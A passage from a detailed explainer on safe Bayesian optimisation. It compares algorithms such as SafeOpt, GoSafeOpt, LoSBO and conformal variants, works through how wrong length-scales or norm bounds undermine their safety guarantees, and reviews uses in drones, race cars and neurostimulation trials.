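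In 2022, Alessandro Bottero and colleagues proposed another way to avoid uninformative trials, called information-theoretic safe exploration. Their method picks the certified input whose result is expected to reveal the most about whether some other input is safe. To do this, it balances how uncertain the other input's safety is against how far away that input is. In the earlier example with one result of 2 at input 0, input 1.0 has a 94 per cent chance of being safe, which leaves 0.34 bits of uncertainty. Input 2.0 has a 61 per cent chance, which leaves 0.97 bits. There is more to learn about input 2.0, but we would learn less about it from a trial at 0.5 because it is further away.

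This differs from choosing the widest interval, because an input can have a very uncertain output and still be almost certainly safe. Measuring such an input more precisely may not settle any question about safety. The method also needs no slope limit or grid of inputs, but like SafeOpt, it expands from the starting point and can't jump to a separate safe region.

### Backup controllers and separate safe regions

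SafeOpt assumes that the searcher can't intervene in a trial after picking an input. But a robot's trial lasts several seconds, so a computer can monitor it and step in. GoSafe, by Baumann and colleagues, uses this to test controllers that it can't certify as safe in advance. If the robot gets close to danger, the algorithm switches to a backup controller known to be able to recover.

GoSafe begins with ordinary SafeOpt steps. It then starts the robot from different states, such as different angles and speeds, to learn which states each known controller can recover from. It tries uncertified controllers only after that, and interrupts a trial when the robot reaches the edge of the states from which a backup controller can recover. An interrupted controller may still be safe, so GoSafe can try it again later if the backups cover more states by then.

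Such an algorithm can cross an unsafe valley because it applies the safety rule to what happens during the trial, not to the controller. A controller that would eventually drive the robot into a wall can still be tried safely if the backup takes over in time. GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best safe controller only if the robot's whole path under that controller stays among states from which a learned backup can recover. Otherwise the algorithm will interrupt the best controller every time.

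On the pendulum, GoSafe found a second safe region that SafeOpt could not reach. The best controller there was only slightly better than the best one in the first region, so the extra trials brought a small gain. Sukhija and colleagues say that exploring the starting states also becomes impractical when a robot has more than about three state variables.

The GoSafeOpt algorithm collects its backups as a by-product of ordinary trials. Suppose controller a has completed a safe trial that passed through state s. If the robot's future depends only on its current state and its controller, switching to a at s will also be safe, no matter how the robot got there. Every state visited in a safe trial therefore has a backup, which is the controller used in that trial.

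During a risky trial, GoSafeOpt continues only while the robot's state x is close enough to some stored state x_s with backup a_s:

$$l(a_s) \ge L_x\big(\|x-x_s\| + \Xi\big).$$

Here l(a_s) is the lower bound on how far the backup stays from danger, L_x limits how fast that margin can change between states, and Ξ is the furthest the robot can move before the next measurement. With l(a_s) = 0.5, L_x = 2 and Ξ = 0.05, the robot has to be within 0.20 of a stored state, or the backup takes over.

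This reasoning works only if safety depends on the worst moment of a trial, such as the smallest distance to a wall. If the limit applied to a motor's total wear, each half of a trial could stay within the limit while the whole trial exceeded it. If this and its other assumptions hold, GoSafeOpt keeps every trial safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

The researchers tested GoSafeOpt on a simulated robot arm with two settings to tune and six state variables. A grid search had shown that the safe settings formed separate regions. In 20 runs of 200 trials, SafeOpt barely improved on its starting point, because the starting set was already close to the best input it could reach. GoSafeOpt came within 0.007 of the best value from the grid search. About 99.9 per cent of its trials were safe, compared with 100 per cent for SafeOpt. GoSafeOpt's failures happened during ordinary SafeOpt steps, not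 during the jumps, and the researchers suggest that SafeOpt would have had similar failures if it had started in the other region.

Backups help only when danger develops slowly enough to detect and stop, as when a robot arm drifts towards a wall. They don't help when a stimulator delivers a single painful pulse, because there is no warning.

### Many settings at once

SafeOpt checks every input on a finite list, which becomes a problem when there are many settings to tune. A grid with 50 values per setting has 2,500 inputs for two settings and almost 10¹⁷ for ten. *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues, 2022) replaces the check of every input with a series of smaller optimisation problems. This saves computing time but does not necessarily reduce the number of trials.

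A shorter list doesn't solve the problem either. A list of 10,000 evenly spread inputs includes 100 values of each setting when there are two settings, but only two or three when there are ten. The nearest untried input may then be too far from the tested ones to certify as safe. According to *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024), safe algorithms can struggle to expand the safe set at all with more than ten settings. The LineBO algorithm has worked with up to 40 by searching along one line at a time.

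To handle hundreds or thousands of settings, Wei and colleagues relax the safety rule. Their algorithm, HdSafeBO, requires each trial to be safe with probability at least α, which the user chooses. It compresses the settings into fewer dimensions while trying to preserve the distances between inputs, and searches only a small region around the best safe input so far. This region grows after a series of successes and shrinks after repeated failures.

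HdSafeBO accepts an input if μ + βσ is at least the threshold, where Φ(β) is at most 1 − α and α is the probability of safety the user requires. The strategy is optimistic, as the paper calls it, only if α is below 0.5, because only then can β be positive and μ + βσ be an upper bound. For α = 0.3, β can be as high as 0.52, and the algorithm may try inputs with a 70 per cent chance of being unsafe. To be 90 per cent sure of safety, the user needs a β of −1.28, which makes μ + βσ an ordinary lower bound.

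The researchers also limit the total depth of the violations, V_T, which is the sum of how far each unsafe trial falls below the threshold. Its expected value satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[V_T] \le (1-\alpha)\sqrt{C\,T\,\beta^c_T\,\gamma_T},$$

where β^c_T is a separate multiplier that grows slowly with the number of trials T. If the information gain also grows slowly, the average violation per trial approaches zero. As with a no-regret guarantee, that still allows unsafe trials to continue indefinitely.

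In a test with 1,000 settings, SafeOpt could not expand from its starting points. HdSafeBO reached an average best output of 3.96, compared with 3.07 for LineBO and 2.90 for constrained expected improvement. Slightly fewer of its trials were unsafe, at 19 per cent compared with 22 per cent for LineBO and 23 per cent for constrained expected improvement. That rate would still be unacceptable wherever a single violation could cause serious harm. The test also suited HdSafeBO well, because the functions depended on only 40 dimensions.

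### Borrowing results from similar problems

All these methods start with little information about the new problem. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) adds results from an earlier, similar problem. Its algorithm, CoSBO, tunes mobile phone antennas while keeping enough users connected. Measuring the effect of one setting can take a day, so saving even a few trials is valuable.

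To tune the tilt of a new antenna, CoSBO first looks for a similar antenna elsewhere. It has no tilt data for the new antenna, so it compares how the antennas respond to another setting, the width of the beam. It then takes ten results from the most similar antenna, gives them less weight than measurements from the new one, and runs the version of SafeOpt that handles several safety functions. The borrowed results can certify several separate regions as safe from the start, so the search may avoid getting stuck in one of them.

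The researchers simulated 15 networks with ten starting points each. With well-matched antennas, CoSBO found the best tilt about seven trials earlier than SafeOpt, which would save about a week in a real network. For beam width, the two algorithms' results largely overlapped. Poorly matched antennas brought no benefit, but they didn't slow the search either.

Borrowed results affect which inputs the algorithm considers safe, as well as how fast it searches. If two antennas respond alike to beam width but differently to tilt, CoSBO could certify as safe a tilt that disconnects users, before it has measured any similar tilts. Giving borrowed results less weight reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The researchers suggest requiring a minimum similarity before the algorithm may borrow results, but leave that for future work.

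## How an input judged safe can turn out to be unsafe

A safety certificate can be relied on only if its assumptions hold, including the assumed length-scale. As before, suppose the prior mean and the danger threshold are 0, the prior variance is 1, and the only result is a noiseless 2 at input 0. This time f is a random draw from a Gaussian process with a length-scale of 1, but the algorithm's model has a length-scale of 2. With β = 2, the certified set extends 1.67 from the tried input, or about 0.83 times the model's length-scale.

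At that distance, the model puts the correlation with the tried input at exp(−1.67²/8) = 0.71. Its prediction is 1.41 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the threshold is two standard deviations below the prediction and the input appears to be safe with a probability of 97.7 per cent. With the true length-scale, the correlation is only exp(−1.67²/2) = 0.25. The correct prediction is 0.50, the correct standard deviation is 0.97, and the chance that the input is unsafe is

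$$P(f < 0) = \Phi\left(-\frac{0.50}{0.97}\right) \approx 0.30.$$

The real risk is about 13 times the model's estimate. The table shows the same calculation for other model length-scales, with the true length-scale always 1.

| Length-scale in the model | Furthest certified distance, β = 2 | Chance that this input is unsafe | Furthest certified distance, β = 3 | Chance that this input is unsafe |
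|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.3% | 0.61 | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 6% | 0.73 | 0.8% |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 15% | 0.91 | 4% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 30% | 1.21 | 14% |
| 4 | 3.33 | 50% | 2.43 | 46% |

A larger β lowers the risk, but by much less than the model predicts. If the model's length-scale is twice the true one, β = 3 gives a 14 per cent risk instead of 0.1 per cent. Reducing the risk to 2.3 per cent would require a β of 4.6.

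The algorithm can't detect the mistake at this stage, because a single output of 2 is equally probable under every length-scale in the table.

### The missing number in the theorem

SafeOpt's theorem treats f as a fixed function and needs a limit B on its norm. To see what such a limit rules out, take a length-scale of 1 and a function with an output of 2 at input 0. If the function falls to 0 within a distance d, its norm must be at least

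$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{1-e^{-d^2}}}.$$

The smallest norm that lets f fall from the measured safe value to the danger threshold is 2.5 if the fall happens within one length-scale, 4.3 within half a length-scale and 8.1 within a quarter. A limit on the norm therefore restricts how suddenly f can drop. A function with a norm of 10 can reach the threshold 0.20 length-scales from the measured input, but setting β = 2 certifies every input up to 0.83 length-scales away as safe.

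A neurologist might be confident that a patient's score hardly changes over 0.125 mA, but cannot tell whether its norm is below 7. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns realistic knowledge of this kind into a usable number. Some give only lower limits and require exact outputs of f. Another describes the norm as a kind of energy that is high for rapidly oscillating functions, which helps intuition but does not give a value for B.

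Implementations therefore use a constant β, from 2 for the quadrotor to 4 for GoSafeOpt, and the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. When no violation is acceptable, users can't find a good constant by trial and error, because the errors would be violations.

A wrong length-scale can also make the theorem inapplicable. For example, a single bump shaped like the squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of 1 has a finite norm if the model's length-scale is below √2. But if the model's length-scale is 2 and the inputs form a continuous range, the norm is infinite, so no B is large enough.

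### How often the rule of thumb fails

Fiedler and colleagues tested how often the confidence band fails, using artificial functions whose norms they could set. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function, they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy results and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel. With β = 2, the true function left the band somewhere for an average of 27 per cent of the data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, so the band almost always held for some functions and failed very often for others.

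A function can leave the confidence band without making the search unsafe, because it may still be far above the threshold or may have risen above the top of the band. The researchers therefore also ran SafeOpt, with a correct slope limit. With β = 2, it tried at least one unsafe input in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst of the 100 functions. The average over all 100 was about 4 per cent of runs.

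They then replaced the constant with a valid formula and called the result Real-β-SafeOpt. Its multiplier is

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I + \frac{K_t}{\lambda}\right) + 2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

where R limits the scale of the real noise and λ is the noise variance in the model. Earlier formulas contain the information gain γ_t, a worst case over every possible set of t trials. This one uses the covariances K_t of the trials actually made, so it is easy to compute. But it still contains B. The researchers tried it with the true norm of 10, with 2.5 and with 20, always with δ = 0.01.

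| | SafeOpt, β = 2 | Real-β, B = 2.5 | Real-β, B = 10 (correct) | Real-β, B = 20 | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that did not start | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% | 0.02% |
| Runs with a violation, average | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs with a violation, worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final performance | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% | 90.9% |

Final performance measures how far the chosen input's output is above the threshold, as a percentage of the distance from the threshold to the maximum. In the runs that did not start, the algorithm presumably could not certify any inputs as safe beyond its starting points.

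With B = 2.5, the average rate of violations was below 1 per cent, but the rate on the worst function was 13 per cent. This does not satisfy δ = 0.01, because the theorem's limit of 1 per cent applies to every function, not just to the average. A patient whose response curve resembles the worst function would face a risk of roughly 13 per cent.

With the correct B, there were no violations in a million runs, but nearly a third of the searches made no progress. Doubling B as a precaution raised that share to two thirds. A user who doesn't know the norm therefore can't just pick a very large number, and Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody knows what would count as very large. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control (2025)*, a follow-up to their paper, concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their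 safety depends on a numerical limit on the norm.

### Certifying without the Gaussian process

The last column of the table belongs to their alternative, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation). It leaves the Gaussian process out of the safety decision and relies on two limits: f changes by at most L per unit of distance, and no measurement error exceeds E. After a result y at input x, it certifies every input x′ for which

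$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

The proof is that the true output at x is at least y − E, and the output at x′ can be at most L d(x, x′) lower, so it is at least y − E − L d(x, x′). In the nerve stimulator example, the threshold was 2, L was 4 points per milliampere and the first score was 5, at 0.5 mA. If readings can be off by up to 0.5 points, LoSBO certifies every current up to 1.125 mA, compared with 1.25 mA without noise. If the limits E and L are both correct, these currents are certainly safe, with no δ involved.

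LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose among the certified inputs, as SafeOpt does. A wrong kernel or a small β can then make the search less efficient but not unsafe, so users can adjust both freely, even during a search. In a test with a length-scale four times too long, LoSBO stayed safe but Real-β-SafeOpt did not, even though it had the correct norm. The paper reports violations in 12.57 per cent of all Real-β-SafeOpt runs, but in 943 out of 10,000 for the worst function. One of these figures must be wrong, because an average can't exceed the worst case, but both are far above the permitted 1 per cent.

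Both algorithms performed worse with a length-scale five times too short than with one that was too long. When the length-scale was right, using a squared exponential kernel for functions generated with a Matérn kernel made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that the length-scale matters more than the type of kernel, and this would fit the calculation at the start of this section.

LoSBO also performed better than Real-β-SafeOpt when the latter had all the correct values, largely because LoSBO subtracts a smaller margin from each result. In the main comparison, errors never exceeded 0.01, B was 10 and the model's noise variance was 0.01. After one trial, with a prior variance of 1, the formula gives β = 10.4 and the standard deviation at the tried input is 0.10. Real-β-SafeOpt therefore puts its lower bound about 1.03 below the prediction, even though the reading is off by 0.01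 at most, while LoSBO subtracts only 0.02. Part of this gap arises because the model assumed much more noise than there was. With a noise variance of 0.0001, Real-β-SafeOpt's margin would have been about 0.14. The comparison therefore somewhat favors LoSBO, though LoSBO would probably still do better with the smaller variance.

LoSBO subtracted 0.02 because the researchers set E to twice the largest possible error. Subtracting that error once is enough to keep the true output above the threshold, but subtracting it twice also keeps the next reading above the threshold, which avoids false alarms.

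LoSBO relies on a largest possible error, E, which normally distributed noise doesn't have. L also has to be right. If the patient's score could really fall by 6 points per milliampere, the score at 1.125 mA might be as low as 4.5 − 6 × 0.625 = 0.75, below the threshold of 2. In the experiments, the researchers computed L from the true function and added 10 per cent, which no user could do with an unknown function. They also chose starting points in the same safe interval as the maximum, so the search never had to cross an unsafe region to reach it.

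SafeOpt's proof that it will eventually find the best input it can safely reach also doesn't apply to LoSBO. The proof relies on using the same confidence bounds to choose inputs and to certify them as safe, and LoSBO separates the two. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore some functions properly, though they didn't come across any.

The main argument for LoSBO is that its assumptions are easier to judge. An engineer may know roughly how sensitive a machine is to a setting and how accurate its sensors are. But for a new patient, a reliable limit on the slope may be almost as hard to find as a limit on the norm.

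### Estimating the norm from data

Another option is to keep the norm and try to estimate it, but trial results alone give only a lower limit. Suppose the length-scale is 1 and two noiseless trials, at inputs 0 and 1, both give 2. The smoothest function through these points has a norm of 2.2, but a function with a norm of 12.8 can pass through the same points and drop to 0 halfway between them.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, use random functions to choose B. In each round, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the results so far, up to noise. It computes their norms, sorts them, and uses one of the higher values as B. With their settings, the theory allows it to ignore roughly the 80 largest norms. A neural network trained on artificial functions also gives an estimate, which can raise B, but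 the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

The method removes the need to guess B in advance, but it assumes that the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The researchers acknowledge that this places a prior on f and essentially makes the method Bayesian. If real response curves are rougher than the random functions, B will be too small. The researchers also allowed a 10 per cent chance that B is too small and a 1 per cent chance that the confidence bounds fail for other reasons, so the guaranteed probability of a safe search is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent.

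In a test on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low for only two. On another function, with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials with B = 1 and failed to find the optimum in the available trials with B = 25. The new algorithm found the optimum safely. When Tokmak and colleagues used it to adjust simulated robots to changed conditions, such as wind acting on a lunar lander, it stayed safe and improved the result in all six tasks. These tests support the choice of random functions for these problems, but they can't show that the same choice would suit a patient.

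The algorithm in these tests also estimates separate norms for small cubes around the tried inputs. A function is often steepest where it becomes unsafe, so using one norm for the whole range can make the search too cautious where f is smooth. But the stated guarantee covers each cube separately, so the risks from many cubes could add up.

### Sampling the noise or the whole function

Most formulas for β also assume that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Heavier tails make readings that are far too high more common, and one such reading can make all the nearby inputs look safe. The chance that a reading is too high by more than four times the noise's scale is about 0.003 per cent for normal noise, but 1.4 per cent for noise that follows the heavier-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

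*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* replaces the assumption about tails with simulation. Before each trial, the algorithm draws many samples from the noise distribution and takes the largest as a limit on the real error. To be 99 per cent confident that the real error exceeds its limit with a probability of at most 1 per cent, and to keep that confidence over all rounds, a search with one function needs 508 samples in round 1 and 966 in round 10. The multiplier is then at most

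$$\beta_t = B + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\eta}}\sqrt{\bar\epsilon_1^2 + \dots + \bar\epsilon_t^2},$$

where the ε̄ are the limits on the errors and η is the noise variance in the model.

This works for heavy-tailed noise and for noise that is larger at some inputs than at others, as long as the user can sample from the noise. It does not reduce the uncertainty about f itself, because the formula still contains B. It is also conservative because it assumes every error is as large as its limit, so the noise term grows with the square root of the number of trials.

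The guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's in one respect because, as the paper states it, it limits the chance of a large error in each round separately rather than across all rounds together. If that chance is 1 per cent per round, the chance of at least one large error in ten rounds could be almost 10 per cent.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* extends the sampling to the function as well as the noise. The user describes f as a sum of chosen basis functions with random coefficients. In each round, the algorithm draws many such functions and adjusts each one to fit the results, allowing for simulated noise. The lower bound at each input is the lowest value that any of the adjusted functions takes there, and the upper bound is the highest.

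This method doesn't use a norm, slope limit or β. The drawn functions can even contain jumps, which ordinary kernels handle badly. However, the method takes more computing time. For 100 inputs and one function, the theory requires about 2,300 draws to keep the chance of error in each round at 10 per cent, and more than 23,000 to keep it at 1 per cent, both with 99 per cent confidence. The noise limits also have a chance of error in each round.

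The main assumption is that f comes from the same distribution as the functions the algorithm draws. If the user includes no functions with jumps and the patient's response has one, the bounds can miss it no matter how many functions are drawn. The paper distinguishes this kind of guarantee, which is an average over functions, from the worst-case guarantee that SafeOpt is meant to provide.

### Learning the prior from related tasks

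Earlier tasks can supply a distribution over functions. A clinic that has tuned stimulators for many patients could use their records to estimate a typical kernel and length-scale for the next patient. Unlike the borrowed antenna results described earlier, these records would provide only the general shape of the response, not predictions for particular settings.

Researchers have proposed learning the prior for safe Bayesian optimisation from earlier tasks. This removes the need to guess a kernel but assumes that the new task resembles the old ones. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) point out in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* that the approach has no formal safety guarantee.

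Suppose that, in the example at the start of the section, 90 per cent of patients have a length-scale of 2, the other 10 per cent have a length-scale of 1, and the clinic uses 2 for everyone. At a distance of 1.67, the average risk is 0.9 × 2.3 + 0.1 × 30, or about 5 per cent. But each patient in the minority faces a 30 per cent risk, and the clinic can't tell in advance who they are.

### Allowing a fixed share of unsafe trials

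Zhang and colleagues' algorithm assumes nothing about the safety function, but it allows a fraction α of trials to be unsafe. It uses online conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of prediction intervals according to how often earlier ones were wrong.

In the version for noiseless measurements, the algorithm keeps a running score Δ, which it updates after each trial:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t - a).$$

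Here err_t is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, a is a target slightly different from α, and η (unrelated to the noise variance above) sets the speed of adjustment. The score determines β. For scores between 0 and 1,

$$\beta_t = \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{1+\Delta_t}{2}\right).$$

At 1 or above, β is infinite and the algorithm may try only inputs from the starting set.

Suppose a search has 100 trials, at most 10 per cent of which may be unsafe, with η = 1 and an initial score of 0.9. The target a is 0.09. β starts at 1.64 and falls to 1.08 after two safe trials. If the third trial is unsafe, the score rises to 1.63, and the algorithm must return to the starting set for eight trials before exploring again.

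This rule keeps the share of unsafe trials within 10 per cent whatever the function looks like, even if the kernel is completely wrong. But the algorithm becomes less cautious after every safe trial, so it tends to use up its allowance of unsafe trials. If the starting set is a single input and there is no noise, the eight trials there bring down the average but produce no new information.

The guarantee is based on the number of unsafe trials, regardless of their severity. A slightly uncomfortable pulse and a seizure would each count as one unsafe trial. The guarantee is suitable when many small failures are tolerable, as in recommending films, but of little use when a single failure ends the search, as in a threshold round.

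When measurements are noisy, the algorithm needs a known limit on how often large errors occur. It then adds a safety margin and keeps the share of unsafe trials at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ.

### When nobody can observe whether a trial was safe

The conformal method requires finding out after each trial whether the trial was safe, which isn't always possible. For example, a new drug may count as acceptable if the patient does no worse than on the standard treatment, but doctors can't observe how a patient given the new drug would have done on the standard one. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) adapts the method to this case.

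If Y is the outcome and ω the tolerated shortfall, the safety function is

$$q(x) = Y(x) - Y(x_{\text{standard}}) + \omega.$$

The second term is unobserved, so the researchers replace it with an upper limit. They fit a prediction model to some of the records from the standard treatment and measure its errors on the rest. The limit is the model's prediction plus a margin that the errors exceeded in only a small fraction ε of those remaining records.

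Suppose a new drug lowers a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, the model predicts that the standard drug would have lowered it by 10 points too, and the tolerance is 3. The trial was safe if judged by the prediction alone, since q = 10 − 10 + 3 = 3. But if the model's predictions are sometimes 4 points too low, the limit for the standard drug is 14, and q = 10 − 14 + 3 = −1. The algorithm then counts the trial as unsafe and becomes more cautious. The limit will still be wrong with probability ε, so some violations will go unnoticed. Avery and colleagues lower the permitted rate of observed violations to compensate.

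The method doesn't require observing safety directly, but it assumes that the old records are representative of the new patients. If the records come from one hospital and the trial is at another with older patients, the researchers give more weight to older patients' records. This weighting corrects only for differences that were recorded. In tests with a chemical reaction simulator and film ratings, the method kept violations within the permitted rate.

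### What no set of results can rule out

Of these methods, only the conformal one makes no assumption about how the safety function behaves between tried inputs, and it can't guarantee that every trial will be safe. However many trials an algorithm has made, some function matches all the results and falls below h at the next new input. Unless an assumption rules out such functions, only trials within the starting set are guaranteed to be safe.

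Sudden drops can also happen in practice. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose deviation from its target is multiplied by a number a at every step. After 100,000 steps, an initial deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if a is 0.9999 but grows to about 22,000 if a is 1.0001. Trials at 0.9997, 0.9998 and 0.9999 would all look fine, even though 1.0001 is unsafe.

An engineer who knows the equation can see the danger at a = 1 without running a trial. Fiedler and colleagues argue that safety should rest on this sort of knowledge, in a form that the people responsible can understand and check. Trial results can help with the checking, but they can only show that an assumption is wrong. If two readings differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs plus twice the largest possible error, then at least one of the two limits is wrong and the search should stop.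 Even if no two readings differ by more than that, the function may still be steeper than L somewhere that nobody has tried.

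## Safe optimisation on robots, machines and patients

The failure rates in the previous section come from artificial functions whose norms and slopes the researchers could compute. An engineer with a new machine knows neither, and has to choose a kernel, a β and a starting point before the first trial. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, that used Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers and ran every trial on real hardware.

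Only 16 of these studies used safe exploration, while 57 used plain Bayesian optimisation with no extensions. The review lists the studies by method and by field, and matching the two lists gives this breakdown:

| Field | Studies | With safe exploration | What the safe studies tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstrators | 26 | 6 | Quadrotors, a pendulum, a rotary drive, miniature race cars |
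| Locomotion | 28 | 2 | Legged robots |
| Industry and process control | 11 | 5 | Electric motors and power supplies, precision machines, a free-electron laser |
| Robot manipulation | 17 | 1 | A soft gripper |
| Medicine | 17 | 0 | |
| Cars | 5 | 1 | A full-size autonomous race car |
| Other | 8 | 1 | A hockey-playing robot |

The rows add up to slightly more than 110 because some studies appear twice. Safe methods are most common in industry, perhaps because a broken machine there costs more than a fallen laboratory robot. The zero for medicine is partly because the search concentrated on robotics and control journals and conferences, and the two patient trials described below appeared elsewhere.

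Three of the 16 studies of safe optimisation date from 2025. They tuned miniature race cars, a synchronous motor and high-precision machines for the semiconductor industry. Even so, Stenger and colleagues conclude that the available methods are much more advanced than those people use outside laboratory demonstrations.

### Tuning a quadrotor

The first real robot to run SafeOpt was a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, the algorithm tuned two gains, which set how strongly the drone reacts to its distance from a target and to its own speed. In each trial the drone had to move one metre sideways, and its score over five seconds depended on its errors and on how hard the controller worked. The researchers classed a setting as unsafe if it scored significantly worse than the starting one. They expected an unstable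 controller to score much lower than that, so the threshold should also prevent crashes.

The starting gains were stable but performed poorly. The search could choose from 10,000 combinations of gains, and the researchers deliberately included some that were certain to crash the drone. They set the length-scale to 0.05 for each gain, on a range 0.7 wide. With their kernel, the scores of two settings that differ by 0.1 in one gain have a correlation of only 0.14, so each trial could establish safety only for settings close to the one tested. The first three trials stayed near the starting point. After 30 trials the drone moved smoothly and quickly to its target, and no tested setting had scored below the threshold.

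According to the paper, an ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started in the far corner of the range, where the model was most uncertain and the controller is unstable. The researchers inferred this from the model and didn't test it in flight. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge found a similar problem when they simulated the tuning of brain stimulation. Standard methods too often tried settings at the edges of the range, one of which is the highest current, because the model's uncertainty was excessive there.

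The serious crash mentioned earlier, which led Berkenkamp and colleagues to add separate safety measurements, happened with a different controller on the same type of drone. Its settings were a time constant, which determines how quickly the drone tries to reach its target, and a damping ratio, which restrains its speed. The score, and with it the safety threshold, now depended only on the drone's distance from the target. The search kept shortening the time constant, which amplified the measurement noise until the drone crashed. The score then dropped abruptly, contrary to the assumptions of the Gaussian process. In the first experiment, the score had included a penalty for strong control actions, so it worsened as the gains became dangerous, whereas the new score did not worsen in advance of the crash.

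The team then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's rotation speed. The drone could hardly perform the manoeuvre at less than 0.4, so even good controllers had little margin. With this limit, the algorithm stopped shortening the time constant before doing so became dangerous and improved the score by increasing the damping instead.

In the next experiment the drone had to fly a circle with a radius of one metre at one metre per second. The starting controller lagged behind its target and flew too small a circle. The search corrected this while keeping the tracking error and the rotation within their limits. The researchers then used the results from slow flights to certify settings for faster ones and raised the speed to 1.8 metres per second. Going any faster would have broken the limit on tracking error.

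### Fixed settings and a race car

Most teams set β to 2 or 3. The most common kernel is the Matérn with smoothness parameter 3/2 and short length-scales.

Many teams also fix the length-scales before the search. If the algorithm re-estimated them during the search, the estimates would depend on trials it had picked itself, and the resulting bounds might not contain the true function. The first quadrotor paper recommends erring towards short length-scales and large variances, although this requires more trials. In the experiments with the second controller, these values were more cautious than the drone required.

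But fixing a length-scale doesn't make it correct. Wischnewski and colleagues (2019) tuned an autonomous race car's estimate of how much grip its tyres had. A higher estimate lets the car accelerate, brake and corner harder, so it finishes the lap sooner. Each trial was one lap, and the safety measurements were wheel slip, the difference in sideways slip between the front and rear axles, and how far the car strayed from its planned path. The algorithm used a separate Gaussian process and limit for each measurement.

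The team tested the method in simulation, with brake pads of varying quality, and on a full-size car. In their review, Stenger and colleagues report safety violations, which Wischnewski and colleagues attributed to wrong settings of the Gaussian process. The review doesn't specify whether the violations happened on the track or in simulation. It lists the study among those that used short, fixed length-scales and β = 2, so these usual precautions did not prevent the violations.

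Stenger and colleagues say this kind of failure is why many later teams kept their settings fixed. An alternative is to certify inputs as safe using a slope limit, as LoSBO does. A team led by Menn has applied LoSBO to a car's steering controller. The review suggests estimating the limit from a simulation or by testing how sensitive the machine is to each setting.

Machines also change with use. Brakes heat up and tyres wear, so a setting that was safe on lap 5 may not be safe on lap 40, and an algorithm that relies on old results can wrongly classify it as safe. Few studies deal with this problem. In one from 2024, Holzapfel and colleagues combined safe exploration with a mechanism that detects and adapts to changes, and applied it to a quadrotor whose behaviour varied over time.

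### Stimulating the spinal cord

Sui and colleagues tested StageOpt, which first expands the safe region and then optimises within it, on a patient paralysed in all four limbs. They wanted to find the spinal cord stimulation that best helped the patient grip. An implant with 32 electrodes delivered one pattern of stimulation per trial, and the patient completed 564 trials over ten weeks. StageOpt chose which electrodes to use. The team tuned the frequency and strength of the pulses separately, by trying every setting within a narrow range.

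Unsafe patterns are often painful and can set back rehabilitation, so every pattern had to stay above a safety threshold. Sui and colleagues describe a set of well-studied therapies as the natural starting point for such a search. The algorithm used comparisons between patterns instead of scores to assess benefit, because people often find it easier to compare two things than to rate each one.

StageOpt tried no unsafe patterns. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400, its patterns were clearly better than the best one the physicians had chosen. At an even pace, 400 trials would have taken about seven weeks.

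The comparison with the physicians is less impressive than it sounds because it sets the algorithm's results against one fixed choice, not against what a physician could have found with another 564 trials. The patient was also practising throughout. If training improved their grip, later patterns would look better than earlier ones even if they were not, and the model does not account for this. The team could have separated the effect of training from that of the patterns by retesting the physicians' pattern at intervals during the ten weeks.

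### Stimulating the brain to reduce tremor

The strongest evidence from patients comes from deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted device sends pulses to a small region of the brain. Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues (2022), in *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, tested two versions of an automated search on 15 people with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor. In the first version, used with ten patients, a clinician set a maximum voltage for each of the electrode's four contacts, and ordinary Bayesian optimisation searched below those limits. In the second, used with seven, safe Bayesian optimisation had to find the limits itself. Two patients took part in both.

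The safe search chose from roughly 100 settings, each combining a contact with a voltage of up to 5 volts in steps of 0.2. It started from 1 volt at each contact. A smartwatch measured the tremor, and patients rated any side effects, such as tingling or muscle contractions, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Only a severe side effect counted as unsafe, but milder ones lowered a setting's overall score.

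With the usual prior mean of zero, which means "no side effects" on this scale, the model would have predicted that high, untried voltages were harmless. The researchers instead fitted a curve to each patient's reports and used it as the prior mean, so that the model predicted more side effects at higher voltages.

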